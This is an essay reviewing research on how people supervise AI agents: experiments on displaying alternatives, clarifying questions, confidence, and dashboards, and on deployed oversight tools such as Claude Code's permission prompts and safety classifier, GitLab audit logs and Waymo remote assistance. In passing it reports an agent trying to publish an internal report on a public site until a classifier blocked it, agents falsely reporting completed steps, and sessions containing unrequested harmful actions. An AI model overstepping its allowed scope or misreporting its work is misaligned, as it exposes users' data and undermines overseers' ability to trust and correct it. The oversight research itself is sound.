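Miller's evaluative AI goes further by setting out evidence for and against each option the person wants to consider. The results so far conflict. Le and colleagues ran two experiments that compared this approach with a recommendation plus its explanation, and with an explanation alone. They measured each piece of evidence by how much more likely it would be if an option were right than if it were wrong:

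weight of evidence = log(probability of the evidence if the option is right ÷ probability if it is wrong)

Suppose the drone's heat camera shows a warm spot in 60% of cases where someone is on the pad and in 10% of cases where nobody is. The warm spot is six times as likely if someone is there, so it has a positive weight for "person". Evidence that is less likely when someone is there than when nobody is would have a negative weight.

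Accuracy improved and underreliance rose slightly, as mentioned above. People also followed the AI less when it was wrong than they did when it gave a recommendation. They paid more attention to the evidence than to their own background knowledge, which could be a drawback where a person is involved because of that knowledge.

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) compared people who got only evidence with people who had no AI and people who got both a recommendation and evidence. It found that evidence alone did not significantly improve decisions. The study hid the evidence until people asked for it, and they made little use of it. Together, the two results suggest that the dashboard should show the evidence against route A from the start, because operators may not ask for it.

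### Doctors choosing sepsis treatments

In medicine, there may be no agreed right answer. Sivaraman and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to make decisions about real cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An AI recommended treatments, and one version of its display also showed alternatives.

Clinicians sometimes accepted or ignored the whole recommendation, but they often followed one part and rejected or delayed another. A dashboard that offers only complete plans makes such partial acceptance harder. A drone operator, for example, might want route A with a later take-off when the dashboard offers only route A as proposed or route B.

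Explanations generally made clinicians more confident in the AI, but some dismissed it for reasons that a list of alternatives would not address. They believed it had learned from less skilled clinicians, so they felt free to ignore advice that matched norms they already didn't follow. Several wanted evidence, such as a randomised trial, that following the AI improved patients' outcomes.

The study can't show whether displaying alternatives reduced overreliance on the AI. Treatment guidelines leave room for judgment, and a patient's outcome doesn't reliably show whether the treatment decision was good. The researchers therefore had no firm standard for counting how often clinicians accepted wrong advice, or for comparing the performance of clinicians using the AI with that of the AI alone.

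### When a second answer corrects a mistake

A second answer can correct a mistake only if it is right and the person recognises it. Suppose the AI's first answer is right in a share *p* of cases, and its list contains the right answer in a share *c*. People who choose from the list will match the AI alone only if they pick out the right answer, when it is there, at least *p* ÷ *c* of the time. For the tasks that Cresswell and colleagues used, a list of three sets these targets:

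| Task | AI's first answer right | Right answer among its top three | How often people must pick it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 83.3% | 95.0% | 88% |
| Emotions | 67.2% | 94.4% | 71% |
| Types of name | 91.1% | 98.3% | 93% |

On the emotions task, people shown three labels were right 55.4% of the time overall, so they chose the right answer in at most 59% of the cases where it was listed, well below 71%. The list included the right answer in many cases where the AI's first answer was wrong, but people lost more accuracy by switching away from correct first answers than they gained by correcting wrong ones.

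The target is easier to meet when the person knows something relevant that the AI does not, for example, that the drone's cargo is irreplaceable. An online worker who reads the same review as the AI has no such advantage.

Showing the second answer also helps when the first is more likely to be wrong. In Bansal and colleagues' review tasks, the AI made eight errors in 50 reviews, seven of them among the 25 where it was less confident. Showing a second answer only for those 25 would cover seven of the eight errors and raise doubts about 18 right answers, compared with 42 if it were shown for all 50.

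Using a model's confidence to decide when to show the second answer works only if confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Xu and colleagues tried 39 ways of measuring or adjusting a model's confidence on three tests of deception, and all of them did little better than chance. On those tests, a dashboard that relied on confidence would often hide the second answer when the operator needed it.

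### What separate questions leave out

In nearly all of these experiments, participants had to answer questions shown on a screen, whereas someone supervising an agent has to notice when there is a question to answer. Xu and colleagues' participants answered up to 17 questions in an hour, but a drone operator might watch hundreds of sound route choices before a bad one. The experiments don't show whether that operator would still be reading the second-best route by then.

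Participants in some of these experiments also received unusually good feedback. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, people judging reviews learned after every answer whether they were right, so they could adjust how much they trusted the AI. An operator who sends the drone along route A and sees it arrive never learns how route B would have gone.

An agent's early choices determine its later options, whereas mistakes on separate questions don't affect one another. If each of ten steps has a prediction set that contains the right action 90% of the time, and misses are independent, the chance that all ten sets contain the right action is only 35%. The 90% rate may not hold at each step, because an early mistake can lead the agent into situations unlike the test cases.

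The wildfire game comes closest to continuous supervision because each move changed where the fire could spread. But players chose every move themselves, so they never watched the agent act. A closer test would let the agent act unless the player intervened, and would include long stretches when the agent made no mistakes.

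## Experiments with language-model agents

In four studies from 2026, an agent carried out a longer piece of work, and people followed its progress or judged what it produced. This is closer to real supervision than experiments with separate questions are. Seeing alternatives had a clear effect on people's conclusions in one study, and people in two others reported understanding or considering more. In the fourth, a new display did not increase the number of the agent's errors that people caught.

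### One extreme analysis or several

Data analysts make many defensible choices, such as which variables to include, and different choices can lead to opposite results. In the Path Maps experiment, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested whether people anchor on the one result an agent gives them. Their 48 participants knew some statistics but were not experts. Each considered whether having children affects how often people have affairs, and whether group size affects capuchin monkeys' chances of winning a fight.

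Participants first marked their own estimate on a scale, with a range to show how unsure they were. They then read results that the researchers described as AI-generated, and gave a new estimate with the results hidden. For one question they saw a single analysis, always the one with the highest or lowest result. For the other, half saw three analyses (the lowest, median and highest results) and half saw nine.

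| Measure | Several analyses compared with one | Nine analyses compared with three |
|---|---|---|
| Weight given to an extreme result | −0.28 (−0.41 to −0.15) | −0.08 (−0.25 to 0.10) |
| Distance from the median result, in standard deviations | −0.95 (−1.78 to −0.10) | −0.45 (−1.66 to 0.77) |
| Width of the uncertainty range, as a share of the scale | +0.02 (−0.02 to 0.05) | +0.01 (−0.08 to 0.09) |
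| Reading time | +138 s (103 to 173) | +26 s (−64 to 115) |
| Load from the task's complexity, 1 to 9 | +0.67 (0.24 to 1.09) | +0.35 (−0.56 to 1.24) |
| Load from the presentation, 1 to 9 | +0.41 (0.01 to 0.80) | +0.11 (−0.77 to 0.97) |
| Useful mental effort, 1 to 9 | +0.18 (−0.15 to 0.51) | −0.17 (−0.84 to 0.49) |

People gave an extreme result much less weight when they could also see other results. The weight of advice fell by 0.28, a standardised effect of −0.63. Because some participants gave odd estimates, the researchers departed from their registered plan and removed weights below −0.5 or above 1.5. The distance from the median, which is calculated without the weight of advice, also fell, though this result was less certain.

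Part of the effect follows from how the researchers calculated the weight. Suppose the three results are −2, 1 and 6, and someone starts at 0. If they see only the 6 and move to 3, they have given it a weight of 0.5. If they see all three results and move to the median, 1, they have given the 6 a weight of 1 ÷ 6, or about 0.17. The lower weight shows that people took the other results into account, but not that they ended up closer to the truth. The researchers acknowledge that neither question has an agreed right answer.

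The baseline was also deliberately extreme, which gave the display as much as possible to correct. An agent that picked one of the nine analyses at random would pick the highest or lowest only two times in nine. At 138 extra seconds per question, people would then spend about ten extra minutes reading for each extreme result the display corrected. The display could still be useful when the agent picks a result nearer the middle, because it shows how far the results vary, but this experiment did not test that case.

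After people saw analyses that disagreed, the uncertainty ranges they marked hardly changed on average, although seven participants said they had widened their uncertainty. Others took the median as the answer or looked for the one correct analysis, and one chose the analysis that best fitted what they already believed. An operator could likewise search a list of alternatives for one that supports a decision they have already made.

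People seldom thought of alternatives themselves, which may be the best argument for showing them. Like the teacher in the aquarium example, they couldn't ask about an option they didn't know existed. When the researchers asked what they would try next, only six of the 48 named a specific different variable or statistical model. Ten mentioned changing the variables or the model without saying how, and one said they would try other approaches but weren't sure which ones.

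Human experts had designed the alternative analyses in this experiment for a benchmark, and the agent only carried them out. An agent that had to come up with its own alternatives might produce nine near-copies, or include an analysis that no expert would defend. A reader who gives equal weight to a bad alternative could end up with a worse estimate than someone who saw only the agent's first choice.

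### Three analyses or nine

The comparison between three analyses and nine is the most direct evidence on how many alternatives an agent's dashboard should show, but it is inconclusive. Only 24 people saw each version, and every interval in the last column of the table includes zero. Judging by the averages, nine analyses may have reduced anchoring slightly more than three did while making the task feel more complex, but the results are also compatible with no difference or a moderate one in either direction.

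Showing three results is still a sensible default because nobody has shown that nine is better, and the reader has fewer to compare. But it doesn't reduce the number of runs. The researchers chose the lowest, median and highest after seeing all nine results, so an agent would have to run all nine to choose the same three. If it ran only three, it would not know whether they covered the full range.

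For the drone, the equivalent would be to score many routes and show a few that differ most in time and risk. Producing alternatives takes almost no time or computation when a planner can score a route in a fraction of a second, but far more when each alternative is an hour-long research run. The researchers did not measure how much time or computation their alternatives required.

About two-thirds of participants preferred seeing several analyses. One participant wanted the agent to mark the analysis it recommended and keep the others visible in case the participant disagreed. Most dashboards would work this way, but the experiment didn't test this design. The battlefield experiment with ranked lists suggests that marking a recommendation would bring back some of the anchoring.

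### Finding rejected paths in a finished run

In the Path Maps experiment, people who saw several analyses had information that the others lacked, whereas the Atlas study changed how easily people could find information that was already available. Suh and colleagues asked 14 researchers for two questions from their own work and had an agent investigate each one unattended for an average of 84 minutes. A typical run produced about 170 items, mostly papers but also hypotheses, experiments and reports.

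Each researcher reviewed one run in Atlas and the other in a workspace with a chat panel and a document viewer. The chat transcript described the same kinds of paths that Atlas drew as a tree, and researchers could also ask the chat agent for a summary or a diagram. They had about 20 minutes per run and worked through six prompts, one of which asked them to find a decision they would have made differently and say whether the agent's reasoning was sound.

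| Median rating | Chat workspace | Atlas |
|---|---|---|
| Decision transparency, 1 to 7 | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| Making sense of the outputs, 1 to 7 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Workload, 0 to 20 | 12.0 | 8.8 |

All three differences are large and unlikely to be due to chance. Every participant preferred Atlas for understanding what the agent had decided and why, and 13 of the 14 reported a lower workload with it. One participant who returned to the chat workspace said they had to word requests precisely to get information that Atlas had displayed. A long log may therefore satisfy a requirement to record rejected options without helping the operator much.

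These ratings measure how well people felt they understood the run. The transparency scale covered whether they could tell which choices the agent had made, why, and which directions it had considered but not pursued. A screen that labels branches "deferred" and "ruled out" is almost certain to score well on the last item. Participants also tried the new tool next to a plain one, which may have encouraged favourable ratings.

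The study doesn't show that the tree alone caused the improvement, because Atlas also added six ways of viewing the papers and results. Runs in the chat workspace also contained more items on average than runs in Atlas (190 versus 151). This difference varied so much between participants that it is probably due to chance, but the extra reading could have added to the workload in the chat workspace.

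The strongest effect was on participants' confidence about what to do next. They felt better able to defend their understanding of the run and more comfortable building on it. This is good if their understanding was correct, but the study could not check that. Two participants who preferred Atlas did not say it had changed what they would do next in their research.

A stronger test would plant a bad decision in each run. For example, the agent could rule out a promising hypothesis by falsely reporting that a dataset is unavailable. If more people caught the false reason when using the tree than when using the transcript, the tree would have improved their oversight as well as their impression of it.

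### Showing implicit choices while the agent works

Atlas shows its tree after the work is finished, when correcting an early choice can mean repeating much of the run, whereas Sidecar shows its cards during the run. Pu and colleagues tested Sidecar with 16 employees of a technology company. Half made short promotional videos and half built small web tools. Each person did one 15-minute task with Sidecar and another on the same platform without it.

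| Median rating, 1 to 7 | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considered alternatives they would not have thought of | 4.0 | 6.0 | 0.021 |
| Noticed choices they had not asked for | 5.0 | 6.0 | 0.242 |
| Understood what the AI was doing | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0.268 |
| Made progress while the agent worked | 2.0 | 5.0 | 0.004 |
| Attention drifted from the task | 6.0 | 3.0 | 0.018 |
| Mental demand | 2.5 | 5.0 | 0.003 |

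The second row is the closest to Sidecar's purpose of exposing implicit choices, and its ratings did not differ reliably with and without Sidecar. With 16 people, the study could easily have missed a real improvement. People already gave fairly high ratings without Sidecar, perhaps because they noticed unwanted choices once they saw the finished result.

Sidecar displayed 54 cards about choices the agent had made and 58 that suggested new directions, such as tracking guests' allergies in a tool for planning shared meals. It also had a chat panel for trying out ideas. The study tested these features together, so the clearer gain, which was in considering alternatives, could have come from suggestions the agent had neither considered nor rejected, rather than from the cards about its own choices.

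The interviews give better evidence on implicit choices. Six people said they had discovered an unwanted decision while the agent was still working. One realised which game the agent was building early enough to change it, whereas without Sidecar they had understood this only when they saw the finished screen. Another stopped the agent on the basis of a card. The study has no matching count for the tasks without Sidecar, so it doesn't show how many of these choices people would have caught anyway.

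Catching a choice early could save little time in these tasks, because the median wait for the agent was only about 75 seconds. It could save much more in runs as long as those in the Atlas study. But few people would sit reading cards for 84 minutes, so longer runs would probably need alerts for the most important choices.

Participants stayed with the work more when they had Sidecar, spending 13% of their waiting time in other browser tabs, compared with 35% without it. They opened 45 of the 112 cards and left most of the others alone. Pu and colleagues did not score the finished videos and tools, and participants' ratings of their own performance did not differ reliably with or without Sidecar.

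The cards were most useful when they concerned what the person was already thinking about. A designer with no coding background saw accurate cards about an algorithm, which they had deliberately left to the agent, when they wanted to know where it had got the spacing and the font. Another participant was comfortable thinking one step ahead, but new cards kept arriving while they were still following up the last one. A drone operator may want to know how the agent valued risk, but not how it rounded the flight times.

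### More confidence, but no more errors caught

The studies of Magentic-UI, Microsoft's web-browsing agent, used tasks with right and wrong answers. In the first, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had 12 people run three tasks at once, one of which was to compare the prices of annual passes and daily tickets for an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed price comparisons were wrong. In six, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price that it couldn't find, and only three people noticed. None of those three reached the correct answer.

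The second study compared the hand-made summaries described earlier. In the third study, the researchers built on the summary that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They put this list beside the agent's full record and linked each line to the screenshots and text it was based on. A green tick marked a requirement the agent had met, a yellow question mark one whose status was unknown, and a red cross one that the evidence contradicted.

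Twelve new participants each checked four finished answers with the ordinary record and four with the new interface. Half of the answers in each set were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could use a web browser to check anything. The counts below are calculated from the published averages.

| | Ordinary record | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
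| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Overall accuracy | 73% | 77% |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer, 1 to 7 | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer, 1 to 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 |

People caught as many errors with the new interface as without it. Accuracy rose slightly because they no longer rejected two correct answers. They took about 40 seconds less to catch an error, but with so few cases the data are also compatible with no time saved.

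The change in confidence is more worrying. With the ordinary record, people who accepted a wrong answer were much less confident than people who accepted a right one, but with the new interface the two groups were about equally confident. A company that sent low-confidence decisions to a second reviewer would have caught some of the missed errors with the ordinary record, but few with the new interface. The confidence figures for missed errors come from only 11 cases per interface, so the size of the change is uncertain.

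The green ticks may be partly responsible. The researchers wrote the list by hand from the agent's own account of what it had done, to imitate an automatic system that relies on the agent's record. If the agent wrongly reported that it had completed a step, the interface showed a tick. A dashboard of rejected alternatives could cause the same problem if it displayed "Route C: checked, airspace closed" when the software had copied the claim without checking the closure.

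The experiment is a weak test of showing alternatives, because a list of assumptions only implies the other options. For example, "Assumed: not a state resident" doesn't show what a resident would pay. The tasks also came from a benchmark with fixed answers, while assumptions matter most when the right answer depends on the user. Three participants disagreed with the assumptions and would have changed them if the task had been their own, but an accuracy score can't measure the benefit of such changes.

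The result is still relevant to the Atlas study, where the strongest effect was greater confidence. A display can make people feel they have checked an agent's work thoroughly without helping them find more of its mistakes. Until someone tests the Atlas display on runs with planted errors, the higher confidence ratings could reflect either better understanding or the same false reassurance.

### Why workload rose in two studies and fell in Atlas

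The three studies that measured mental load seem to disagree, but they compared their displays with very different alternatives.

| Study | Screen used for comparison | What people had to do | Load with the new display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path Maps | one analysis | estimate an effect | higher |
| Sidecar | the ordinary page, with nothing added | make a video or a web tool | higher |
| Atlas | a transcript that already described the alternatives | find and judge the agent's choices | lower |

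People probably found the work harder with the displays in the Path Maps and Sidecar studies because both displays gave them more to think about. In the Path Maps study, people who saw one analysis could read it and give an estimate without having to work out what else the agent might have done. In the Sidecar study, people without the cards could spend the wait answering messages or looking at lunch menus.

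The Atlas prompts required all participants to look for points where the agent had considered other options. In the chat workspace, this meant searching a long transcript and remembering its contents. The tree removed much of that searching. The lower workload therefore shows that a tree makes alternatives easier to review, but not that reviewing them is less work than ignoring them. This fits the earlier prediction that the display's effect on workload depends on what people would do without it.

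Differences in scale and timing may also have contributed. Atlas used a standard workload questionnaire after two reviews of similar length, while the Sidecar questions compared active work with a wait during which people could rest. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving Atlas users a task that does not mention alternatives, such as writing a short summary of the findings. If the comparison with the other studies is right, the tree's workload advantage should shrink or disappear.

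Added mental load can be useful. Sidecar's users welcomed the extra thinking about their project but disliked having to work out how each suggestion related to what the agent was doing. The Path Maps questionnaire was meant to distinguish these two kinds of load. Responses showed more load from the task and its presentation, but only weak evidence of more useful effort. Shorter labels and clearer links could reduce the unwanted load without removing the alternatives.

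### Asking the operator first

An agent can avoid some wrong choices by asking the user first. In the aquarium example, one question about where the children live would have prevented the surcharge. Only two participants in the first Magentic-UI study noticed the agent's assumption about residency, and one noticed because the agent asked. Six of the 12 participants said they liked such questions and wanted more, and two suggested grouping the questions into one interruption.

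The best evidence for asking for missing information comes from programming. *Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026) tested agents on a benchmark of real software problems, using descriptions that lacked important details. A standard single-agent system solved 61.2% of the problems. When a separate part of the system looked for missing information and decided whether to ask about it, the rate rose to 69.4%. An agent with the complete descriptions solved 70.8%, so asking closed about 85% of the gap caused by the missing details. The system also asked more often on harder problems.

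Questions suit these tasks well because the missing detail exists and the agent just doesn't have it. But people often have no ready answer about their preferences. In the first Magentic-UI study, some participants changed their goals after seeing what the agent had found. Five, for example, added menu items. Like the drone operator who asks for speed and then picks the safer route, they needed to see the choices before deciding what they wanted.

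An agent also has to notice when it should ask a question. *ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents, found that agents given only one turn most often failed by picking a likely meaning and carrying on. An agent asked to "clean up" some data, for example, might delete every row with a missing value. *CLEAT* (2026) describes an agent trained to ask useful questions. It asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions and judged correctly whether to ask in about 84% of all cases.

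Agents can also ask too many questions. In a study of an engineering-design agent, *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026), allowing the agent to ask questions corrected all six of its remaining misreadings. But it also asked 45 questions about tasks whose instructions were already complete. If each took 20 seconds to answer, an engineer would spend 15 minutes on needless questions, or two and a half minutes for each misreading corrected. That is worthwhile if the engineer is at their desk, but not if the agent stops at midnight and waits until morning for an answer.

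*CONTRA* (2026) tries to improve the questions that coding agents ask by collecting many possible questions and keeping only those whose answers would change the program. With a limit of five questions, it balanced asking necessary questions and avoiding unnecessary ones better than the methods it was compared with, for agents built on four different models.

Listing assumptions afterwards also produces false alarms. In the engineering study, free-text notes mentioned an assumption in five of six wrong specifications, but also in 19 of 41 right ones. An engineer who checked every specification with such a note would open 24 and find five errors. This is better than checking all 47 to find six, but the word "assumed" alone is a weak warning, so the dashboard would also need to show which assumptions could change the design.

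### When a question is worth the interruption

Asking the operator takes time on every choice, while showing alternatives afterwards loses the most time when the agent guessed wrong. Suppose a question takes 30 seconds to answer and a listed alternative takes 10 seconds to read. Suppose also that the operator notices half of the agent's wrong guesses, close to the rate at which people caught wrong answers in the third Magentic-UI study, and that redoing the work then takes 10 minutes, while an unnoticed mistake loses an hour.

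If the guess is wrong in a share *p* of cases, the average cost in seconds of showing the alternative afterwards is

10 + *p* × (0.5 × 600 + 0.5 × 3,600) = 10 + 2,100*p*

| Chance that the guess is wrong | Ask first | Show afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30 seconds | 115 seconds |
| 0.5% | 30 seconds | 20.5 seconds |

With these invented figures, asking is better than guessing when the chance of a wrong guess is above about 1%. This suggests asking about a few doubtful choices and listing the rest. The calculation assumes that the operator is available and can answer correctly, and that the agent can estimate how likely its guess is to be wrong. The results on clarifying questions suggest that making this estimate is difficult.

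Some choices appear only after the agent has started work. It may not know that an aquarium charges by residency until it opens the ticket page, so it can't list that question at the start. If it shows both prices before buying, as suggested earlier, the teacher spends only a few seconds reading them.

Suh and colleagues built both methods into Atlas. Before an unattended run, Atlas asks a few questions about things like the research focus and the kind of experiments to run. During the run, the agent can only raise decisions that nobody planned for, that have real consequences, and that reasonable people could disagree about. The run then pauses briefly, and if the researcher doesn't answer, the agent continues with a default they agreed on beforehand.

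For the study, the team left the opening questions unanswered and let the agent decide those matters itself. Participants may therefore have found choices in the tree that they could have settled at the start. Their ratings apply to a tree produced without asking them first, and people might learn less from the tree in ordinary use.

### A direct comparison is still missing

No experiment seems to have compared, on the same task, an agent that asks people questions beforehand with one that shows them alternatives afterwards. Studies of questions mostly measure whether the agent solves the task or asks at the right time, while studies of displays measure what people notice, believe or feel. A success rate of 69.4% on software problems therefore can't be compared with a 0.28 fall in the weight that people gave an extreme result.

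Two existing studies have most of the parts such an experiment needs. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), people either answered clarifying questions or went straight to a prepared response, then marked which of three decisions in the response they wanted changed, based on their own preferences. A new experiment could add a third group that skips the questions and sees an alternative beside each decision. Researchers could then measure how many unwanted decisions each group accepted and how long people spent on questions, reading and changes.

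*Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026) compares a spreadsheet agent that proposes a plan first with one that acts at once. To track when people discover what they want, the researchers recorded whether users stated each requirement unprompted, in reply to a question, after seeing a plan, or after seeing the agent's edits. Questions at the start failed to bring out the requirements that people stated only after seeing edits, and a display of alternatives could help most with these.

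## What deployed systems show and what their users report

None of the seven displays in this table gives the operator a separate record of the options an agent considered and rejected. Some let the operator choose, either before the agent acts or between finished results.

| Display | As described in | What the operator sees | Other options on screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, permission prompt | August 2026 | one command to approve or refuse | none |
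| Claude Code, plan | August 2026 | one plan to approve or reject | only if the plan mentions them |
| Claude Code, question | late 2025 | a few possible answers | all the answers offered |
| Codex, parallel attempts | June 2025 | several finished versions of one task | the other versions |
| GitLab, audit page | October 2026 | a list of what each agent did | none listed separately |
| Waymo, remote assistance | May 2024 | camera views and a request from the car | paths the person can propose |
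| PJM, grid dispatch | 2020 | three schedules for power plants | the two schedules not approved |

### Coding agents

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask the user before running any command that the settings didn't already allow. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) says that new sessions on most individual and team plans would skip these prompts from 14 August. Instead, a classifier checks each action and blocks those that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

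A blocked command is a rejected alternative, and the software can identify which check stopped it. In one case at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. A classifier blocked the attempt, and the user decided what to do next. A dashboard could list such a case accurately without asking the model to explain it afterwards.

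Claude Code can also present a plan for the whole job before it starts. The user sees one proposal to judge, and the approaches the agent passed over appear only if it mentions them. The multiple-choice questions that Anthropic added in late 2025 show options side by side, but only for choices the agent has recognised as worth asking about. The agent would not ask about an implicit choice, such as which number a sequence starts from.

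In June 2025, OpenAI let its coding agent, Codex, attempt the same task several times at once so that the user could pick the best version. Each unchosen version is a complete alternative that the user can run and test. But the user has to read several sets of code changes instead of one, and the versions may all share the same implicit choice.

Running several agents at once doesn't always produce alternatives. *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, Osmani's blog post about coding tools, describes setups in which each agent has its own copy of the code and may be working towards a different goal. When the goals differ, the results are parts of a larger job, so the user has no alternatives to compare.

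### A company dashboard for many agents

GitLab is a platform on which companies store, test and release software. Version 19.5, released on 15 October 2026, made the governance of agents a central feature, according to InfoQ's *GitLab 19.5 Makes Agentic Development a Governed Part of the DevOps Platform* (2026). GitLab's documentation from that month, *Audit AI events*, describes a governance page that lists every session by GitLab's own agents. Each row gives the agent type, project, start time and number of recorded events. Opening a session shows those events in chronological order.

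GitLab's page has no field for rejected options. If an agent wrote that it had considered another fix, that text might be in a recorded response, but a reviewer would have to open the right event to find it. For some kinds of work, GitLab keeps only details such as timing, status and tool names, so the text would be missing.

Only someone with the owner role for a company's top-level group can open GitLab's page, so the developer who gave the agent its task often can't see it. The feature was still in beta in October, and GitLab stored no events until an administrator turned storage on. These limits make the page more useful for investigating an incident than for supervising a decision.

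GitLab extended its logging a month later. KIberblick's *GitLab 19.6* (2026) reports that the version released on 19 November records every action agents take through GitLab's MCP server, a standard connection that outside agents such as Claude Code can use. Each entry records who did what, to which resource and when, and is marked so that auditors can tell agents' actions from people's. An equivalent entry for the drone would be "14:02, planning agent, drone 7, route A". It would help an investigator establish who sent the drone, but not whether route B would have been better.

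### Driverless cars and electricity grids

Remote assistance for driverless cars partly reverses the usual roles, because a person makes suggestions and the car evaluates them. In May 2024, Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, described how its system works. When a car encounters something confusing, such as an unusual arrangement of traffic cones, it can contact a person who sees its camera views. The person can mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane or propose a path. The car remains in control of the driving.

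In Waymo's system, the person proposes a path and the car may reject it. A useful display would therefore explain why the car refused, for example because it detected a kerb that the cameras barely show. Waymo's description covers what the person can tell the car, but not a record of the paths the car had already scored and rejected.

Software has proposed actions in grid control rooms for much longer. PJM runs the electricity grid in all or part of 13 US states, and its software repeatedly works out how much each power plant should generate. In 2020, PJM's independent market monitor reported that each run produced three schedules based on different assumptions about demand, and that a dispatcher approved one.

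With those three schedules, the dispatcher can see what the software would recommend if the demand forecast was wrong, which many pilots in the flight-planning experiment failed to ask about their own forecast. But the schedules don't include different ways of meeting the same demand, so they leave out most of what the software rejected.

Grid software also calculates how much each constraint costs. Suppose a power line is full, and an extra megawatt-hour costs $20 from a plant behind the line but $50 from one closer to the city. One more megawatt of capacity on the line would save $30 an hour, which engineers call the line's shadow price. An operator who sees this price has a reason to check whether the limit could safely be raised, just as a drone operator who sees "airspace closed" has a reason to call air traffic control. The operator doesn't need to see the thousands of rejected schedules.

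### How often people approve

Anthropic reports from its usage data that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. The announcement doesn't give the number of users or the period covered. The figures suggest that people are more willing to reject a plan for a whole job than a single command.

The 97% figure leaves out many commands that users had approved in advance. As of June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skipped the prompts entirely. People may reject a plan because they want to change one line, so a 39% rejection rate doesn't mean 39% of plans were bad.

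Anthropic also tested whether people read the prompts. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though nothing dangerous could run.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

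Testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. Testers refused a dangerous command about 17% of the time when it came early in a session, but only about 5% of the time after they had answered at least 50 prompts. They were working in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than ordinary users. The comparison with the classifier also leaves out how many harmless commands it blocks, just as counting only wrong acceptances in the convoy experiments would leave out wrong rejections.

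A high approval rate alone would not have revealed this problem. Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 prompts involve dangerous commands and users reject 300 of the 10,000. If users catch dangerous commands as rarely as the testers did, only one or two of those 300 rejections stop a dangerous command. Users reject the rest for other reasons, such as not wanting the command.

The Decoder reports that in an earlier Anthropic study, published in February 2026, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that the share rose with experience. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users interrupted the agent more often. They seem to have moved from checking every step to stepping in when something looked wrong. An operator who works this way would rarely open a list of alternatives for an ordinary choice,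 so the dashboard would need to draw attention to unusual choices.

### Who makes the decisions

Approval rates cover only the choices that reach the user. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines the rest, using about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each session, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each to the user or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it.

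Each user instruction set off about ten agent actions, so most choices about how to do the work happened between messages. A display of alternatives could reveal these choices. They are also the hardest to count, because a model that lists decisions from a transcript may miss one that neither the user nor the agent mentioned. The agent's true share of these choices could therefore be higher than 80%.

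The study can't show how many of these decisions users would have wanted to make. Someone who asks for a working web page may be happy to let the agent choose file names but want to decide who can see customers' addresses.

### Why usage data can't establish cause

People may reject plans more often than permission prompts because plans give them more to judge, but other differences could also contribute. A plan usually arrives before the work starts, when changing direction is easy, while dozens of prompts can arrive in the middle of a task. People who ask for plans may also be more careful in general.

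Anthropic's comparison of real sessions has the same difficulty, because users chose between manual approval and auto mode themselves. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic still recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems, so manual sessions may have included more work in which serious harm was possible.

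The published rates also cover only flagged sessions, so they depend on how often each mode is flagged. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, of which 10 contain serious harm. If the safety system flags 160 manual sessions and 420 auto-mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates among flagged sessions are 6.3% and 2.4%, which matches the published difference even though both modes are equally safe. These counts are invented, but the announcement doesn't report how often each mode was flagged, so we can't rule out this explanation.

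A company could test whether showing alternatives changes what people approve by randomly adding the runner-up to some plans but not others. It would also need to check which plans were good, because a higher rejection rate could mean more caution without better judgement.

### How users discover what an agent decided

Before building Atlas, Suh and colleagues interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers who used coding agents almost daily, some for runs of more than 19 hours. All 12 had trouble working out what an agent had decided and why. One had seen an agent drop promising hypotheses without a visible reason.

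Several researchers had found important choices by luck or because they knew the subject well. One discovered that an experiment had used a sample of 20 instead of 2,000. In another case, a faulty condition in the code had invalidated an entire experiment, and the researcher noticed only because the result looked suspicious. A third had checked that the agent followed its plan, then found an error in how it had carried the plan out.

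This last case matters because many people rely on the plan. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. Several judged the agent's finished work by the quality of its plan, assuming it had followed the plan. A dashboard that takes its alternatives only from the plan will miss every choice the agent made later.

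People also missed choices that were on the screen. In the first Magentic-UI study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues saw one participant accept a log entry that listed three items in a shopping cart when the browser had added only two. Another noticed that the agent was not on the aquarium's official website but trusted it anyway. The aquarium's prices changed from day to day, and three participants each wanted a different calculation, based on the average price, the highest price or weekends only. Showing the rejected calculations would have let each of them pick the one they wanted without starting again.

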